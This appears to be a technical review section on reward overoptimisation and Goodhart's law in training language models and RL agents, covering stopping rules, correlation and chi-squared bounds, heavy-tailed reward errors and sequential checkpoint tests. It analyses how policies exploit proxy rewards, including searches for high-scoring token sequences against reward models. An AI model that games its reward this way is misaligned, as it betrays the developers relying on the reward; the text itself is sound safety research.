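The rule also gave up true reward that training to the end would have achieved. The average loss was 10% in random networks, 21% in trees, 30% to 41% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. In random networks the median loss was only about 0.1%, so most of the average loss came from a minority of cases.

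Even in the cases with a drop, stopping early often cost more than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the reward lost by stopping, against the size of the drop:

$$\text{loss} = 0.388 - 1.863 \times \text{drop}.$$

The line crosses zero at a drop of 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. On average, then, the rule beat training to the end only if overoptimisation would have lowered the score by more than 0.21. The points scatter widely around the line, so this is only a rough guide to when the rule is worth using. In a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers recommend the rule for cases where preventing overoptimisation matters much more than performance.

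More information about the true reward can let the rule allow more training. In the example with $\theta = 30°$, the move with a cosine of 0.45 becomes safe if new evidence shows that the angle is at most 26°. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure that improves the proxy whenever the next move is unsafe, then continues training. If the improved proxies converge to the true reward, the policy converges to one that is optimal for the true reward. The new evidence could come from expert labels or a second evaluator, but it helps only if it narrows down the true reward.

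### Objections to the angle rule

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, maximising it gives a result within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Serious failures happen when the proxy stops tracking the goal at all. His example is a British bounty on dead snakes, which worked as a measure until people began to farm snakes. A bound on the angle seems to assume that this kind of failure does not happen.

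One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. By this measure, the snake bounty was never close to the real goal, although it looked close on the behaviour people had seen. This answers the objection to the theorem but makes the rule harder to use, since a developer would have to know how the proxy performs on behaviour that has not occurred. The paper suggests estimating $\theta$ from the amount of training data or from expensive evaluations of the true reward. The author conceded in the discussion that many of the quantities are hard to approximate.

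Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In the game Mario, a proxy might reward moving right. Early training on this proxy also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a true reward for falling into pits would rise at first, then drop once he learned to jump. A rule that protects every such reward would have to stop training before Mario learned to pass the first obstacle. Someone replied that a bound on $\theta$ excludes rewards so unlike the proxy. That works if the bound is tight, but the respondent did not yet think highly of any existing idea for obtaining one.

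Both problems are worse for language models. Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating occupancy measures from sampled behaviour, but acknowledge that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. Even an exact calculation could be unhelpful. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers, half with a proxy reward of 1 and half with 0. Shifting probability evenly from all the bad answers to all the good ones has a cosine of 1, but shifting it from one bad answer to one good answer has a cosine of only 0.0014, which the rule allows only if $\theta$ is below 0.08°. Real prompts have far more possible answers, and training often concentrates probability on a few of them. The rule would then end training almost immediately, unless the proxy were nearly perfect even on nonsensical answers.

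### Correlation under the starting model

A developer can avoid giving nonsense so much weight by comparing the rewards on outputs that the starting model actually produces. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $r$ on those outputs. The two may differ arbitrarily on outputs that the starting model never produces, so the policy has to avoid these. To measure how far the policy has moved, they use the chi-squared divergence, which for a chatbot's answers is

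$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

This rises much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours outputs that were rare before.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound from the same assumption. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting model, and let $G$ be the gain in average proxy reward. The true reward equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Training raises the proxy by $G$, and it can lower the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$. So

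$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

This is the earlier formula for the guaranteed gain, with $r = \cos\theta$, except that it now weights each answer by its probability under the starting model.

Best-of-n sampling shows how far the guarantee reaches, because one can calculate its divergence exactly as $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and $r = 0.8$, the bound gives:

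| Answers sampled per prompt | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the remainder does not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −1.17 | 1.87 |

A developer who wants the highest guaranteed gain would stop at four or five samples, where the KL divergence is less than one nat. If the proxy's remaining errors are harmless, the true reward is still rising at 64 samples.

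In reinforcement learning, too, the bound usually stops guaranteeing improvement early on. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$, so at a KL of 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With $r = 0.8$, the proxy would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. A more realistic gain of 3 standard deviations is enough only below about 3.3 nats.

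The correlation is easier to estimate than the angle. If experts graded 300 of the starting model's outputs and the correlation were near 0.8, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.02. But a sample of that size will probably miss rare disasters. Suppose one output in a million is so harmful that its true reward is 1,000 standard deviations below the average of the rest, and the proxy does not reflect the harm. Such outputs would double the variance of the true reward and lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.57, but a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none of them.

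Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties in five environments. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a penalty on changes in individual actions, even at its best setting, did not improve on the starting policy. Small changes in dose accumulated and took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which includes the states a policy reaches, achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer. In that environment, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for training without a penalty.

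The scores with a penalty use the best weight for each method as measured by the true reward, which amounts to oracle selection.

### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

A KL limit gives a weaker guarantee because it lets a policy make very rare outputs much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make the proxy reward meaningless, even at a tiny KL divergence, if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

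Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of all outputs with a proxy reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. These outputs add at least $c$ to the average reward, because each is worth more than $t$. If $p_t$ is their original probability, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{p_t}.$$

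With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero.

As an example, let the starting policy's rewards exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x \ge 1$, and let $c = 1$:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it, after the change | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1.34 | 0.37 | 10 |
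| 100 | 1% | 1.48 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

In the last row, 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as good as before, and all the gain comes from the remaining one. A larger $c$ would make the gain arbitrarily large, and the KL divergence would still go to zero. A limit on chi-squared divergence rules out these policies, at least when the reward has a finite variance, as it does here.

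If true quality has light tails, a tight KL limit still prevents large losses because it keeps average quality close to the starting model's. The developer then gets a model that has a much higher proxy reward but is no better. If true quality has a heavy tail of disasters, the same construction produces a policy with a severe average loss and almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the rewards mostly appeared light-tailed. The best exploit they found by searching for high-scoring token sequences was extremely improbable under the language model. Using it for 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only 0.02, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence from the language model. Their search covered a tiny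 fraction of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out a better exploit. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can also remove real differences, such as the one between a large financial loss and a ruinous one.

A proxy with light-tailed errors can still be overoptimised if the errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes average quality rise without limit. Real reward models do get overoptimised, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that their errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has normally distributed errors only when quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but if they vary more than quality does, nearly all outputs with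 a very high proxy reward have a quality below 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the tail of the error distribution to distinguish cases where too much optimisation is useless from cases where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal, and finds that the tail alone does not determine which case applies. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the true goal is small. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A developer would therefore need to know how errors relate to quality, but samples from the starting model give little information about that relationship in the far tail.

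### Stopping at a time chosen from the data

Even if the assumption about the proxy is valid, a statistical problem remains, because developers estimate rewards from samples and look at the estimates repeatedly. A guarantee for a stopping time fixed in advance does not cover one chosen because the data happened to look good. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate checkpoint 5% of the time. If a developer applies it to 20 inadequate checkpoints, with independent errors, and stops at the first pass, the chance of accepting one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

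Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, address this problem for the basic algorithm behind most model training. Let $Q_t$ be the unknown error at step $t$. They construct upper bounds $U_t$ that hold at all steps at once:

$$P(Q_t \le U_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The run stops when the bound $U_t$ falls to $\varepsilon$, the largest error the developer will accept. The true error can exceed $\varepsilon$ at that step only if the bound fails there, and the probability that the bound fails at one or more steps in the run is at most $\delta$. The developer can therefore check the bound as often as they like.

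*Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues, 2026) sharpens these bounds for strongly convex problems, in which the objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. In the paper's experiments, the rules could stop after several orders of magnitude fewer steps than a guarantee for a fixed time would require. The user has to know limits on the objective's curvature and on the noise in the gradients. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and for non-convex problems the guarantee in the earlier paper is only that the gradients have become small on average, which can also happen at a poor solution.

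A more basic limitation for choosing a checkpoint is that the certificate applies only to the objective that training optimises. A guarantee about the test signal would need data on that signal. If the training objective is a faulty proxy, the rule certifies that the run is close to the proxy's optimum, which may be the worst place to stop.

When such data arrive gradually, a developer can use an e-process, described in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026). It works like a bet against the claim that a later checkpoint is no better than an earlier one. Experts compare the two checkpoints' answers to randomly chosen prompts without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. The stake starts at 1, grows by 20% each time the later checkpoint wins and shrinks by 20% each time it loses. If the later checkpoint has at most a 50% chance of winning each comparison,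 the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can check the stake after every comparison and switch to the later checkpoint once the stake reaches 20.

If the later checkpoint's true win rate is 60%, the test takes about 150 comparisons. Each comparison took an expert over an hour in GDPval, and at that rate testing one pair of checkpoints would take about a month of an expert's working time. Testing ten pairs with a combined error rate of 5% would raise the required stake to 200 and the number of comparisons to about 260 per pair.
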